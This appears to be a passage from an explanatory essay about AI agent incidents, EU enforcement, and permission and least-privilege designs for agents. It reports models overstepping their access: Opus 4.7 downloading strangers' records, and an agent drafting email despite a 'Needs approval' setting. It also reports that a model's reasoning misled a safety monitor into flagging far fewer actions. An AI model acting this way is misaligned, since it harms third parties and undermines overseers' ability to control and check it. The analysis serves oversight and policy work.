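A mistaken belief excuses someone only if they hold it and it is reasonable. An actor who fires a gun after being carefully assured that it is harmless may be blameless, even if the person who loaded it is not. Mythos 5 at first had a fairly good reason to think it was in a simulation, because Anthropic had told it that it had no internet access. That belief became harder to defend as contrary evidence accumulated. The excuse doesn't apply to Opus 4.7, because it believed the company was real.

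It isn't clear that a model can deserve blame, but it still matters whether its belief was reasonable. If it was, fixing the test environment might be enough. If the model was explaining away evidence, its training needs to change too.

Anthropic can't excuse itself by pointing to the model's mistake, because Anthropic's instructions helped cause it. Anthropic also believed that the environment was sealed, but it acknowledges that checking the connections beforehand and watching the tests as they ran would have helped. Irregular shares responsibility for the environment it built.

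Anthropic had also trained two versions of Mythos 5, one with and one without some early exercises designed to teach it proper boundaries, for instance by rewarding it for accepting that a task was impossible. Employees found the version without the exercises much more usable, and Anthropic released that one. Anthropic now thinks that leaving the exercises out was a mistake and probably contributed to the model's unusually bad behaviour.

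The people whose records Opus 4.7 downloaded have just as strong a complaint however understandable the mistake was. They should be told what happened and get help with any damage.

A model should treat systems as real unless someone responsible says otherwise, and check again if the evidence contradicts what it was told. If it always assumes it is in a simulation, it will often be right, since many of its training environments are simulated, but when it is wrong it may harm a stranger. That is worse than the testers losing a test because the model took a simulation for reality.

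### Europe's response

The European Union's AI Office, which enforces the AI Act for the most powerful models, has asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that the companies had already volunteered documents, which the office found insufficient. In its first round of requests to AI developers, the office also asked whether their models run in environments the models can't break out of.

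In early December, the European Commission was still assessing replies from OpenAI and Anthropic, and formal investigations could open in December or January, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Commission can fine companies up to 3% of their yearly sales.

Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) discusses whether the EU AI Act covers models that escape from tests. The Act exempts research, and some lawyers think this exempts testing too. Stanciuc notes the opposing view that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. Morally, the exemption is a poor defence. It makes sense to give researchers more freedom while their experiments affect nobody else, but that reason no longer applies when a model is downloading a stranger's records.

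### Asking the user for permission

Companies can also restrict what agents are able to do. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) surveys 21 proposed permission systems and five commercial agents. An agent might need permission to read a folder or send an email. The user may set rules in advance or decide each time, or the system may predict what she would allow based on the task she gave the agent.

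Ordinary software can enforce the rules predictably, but somebody has to specify them exactly. A second AI model can judge each action instead, but the agent's reasoning may mislead it. When tested on the Mythos 5 session, one of Anthropic's monitors flagged about 1% of the model's actions. When the researchers removed the model's reasoning, which had persuaded the monitor that the environment was simulated, it flagged about 50%.

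The remaining option is to ask the user about each action, but people who get too many requests tend to approve too much. Suppose an agent asks Nadia for permission 40 times a day and one request in 1,000 is harmful. She will get a harmful request about every 25 days, and by then she has probably stopped reading them. Jenkins and colleagues argue that a person overseeing an agent must be able to understand what it is doing and have the power and authority to intervene. Someone who clicks "allow" out of habit can still intervene, but she doesn't understand what the agent is doing.

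Michael and Roesner found that commercial agents tended either to ask for permission often or to give users little control. When they tested the products in May and June, ChatGPT's ordinary chat mode asked before every action that needed permission. Its agent mode, which works in a remote browser, had no permission settings and used Gmail freely. When set to "Needs approval", Claude still created an email draft without asking, and said it had inferred permission from their request. They found no way within Claude Cowork, a desktop agent, to permanently withdraw access to a folder. Companies update these products often, so some of this may have changed.

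A more basic problem is that these systems request permission from the user, who may have no right to grant it. Nadia can click yes to let the agent use the clerk's password without the finance office seeing the request. The agent should ask whoever controls the folder. Only one of the 21 proposals addressed malicious users.

### Least access and unfinished tasks

Security engineers follow a rule called least privilege, giving a program only the access it needs for its task. An agent should also lose that access when the task is finished, and shouldn't get itself more along the way. One of the surveyed systems calculates the smallest set of privileges a task requires.

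The rule leaves some tasks unfinished. Suppose ten of Nadia's next 100 tasks lead to a closed folder, and the owner would allow access in eight of those cases. An agent that waits for an answer delays eight legitimate tasks to avoid opening two folders against the owner's wishes. The delay may be frustrating the night before a deadline, but without asking, the agent can't know which two the owner would refuse.

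Respecting access limits may also reduce an agent's usefulness less than developers fear. When Anthropic left the exercises on boundaries out of Mythos 5's training, it had weak evidence that they made the model lazier, but it no longer thinks they were particularly responsible. An agent can also reduce delays by asking early for the access it expects to need and working on other parts of the task while it waits.

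Often the agent can ask for the information it needs instead of asking for access. Nadia needs only one number, and the clerk can send it to her without giving anyone access to the folder.
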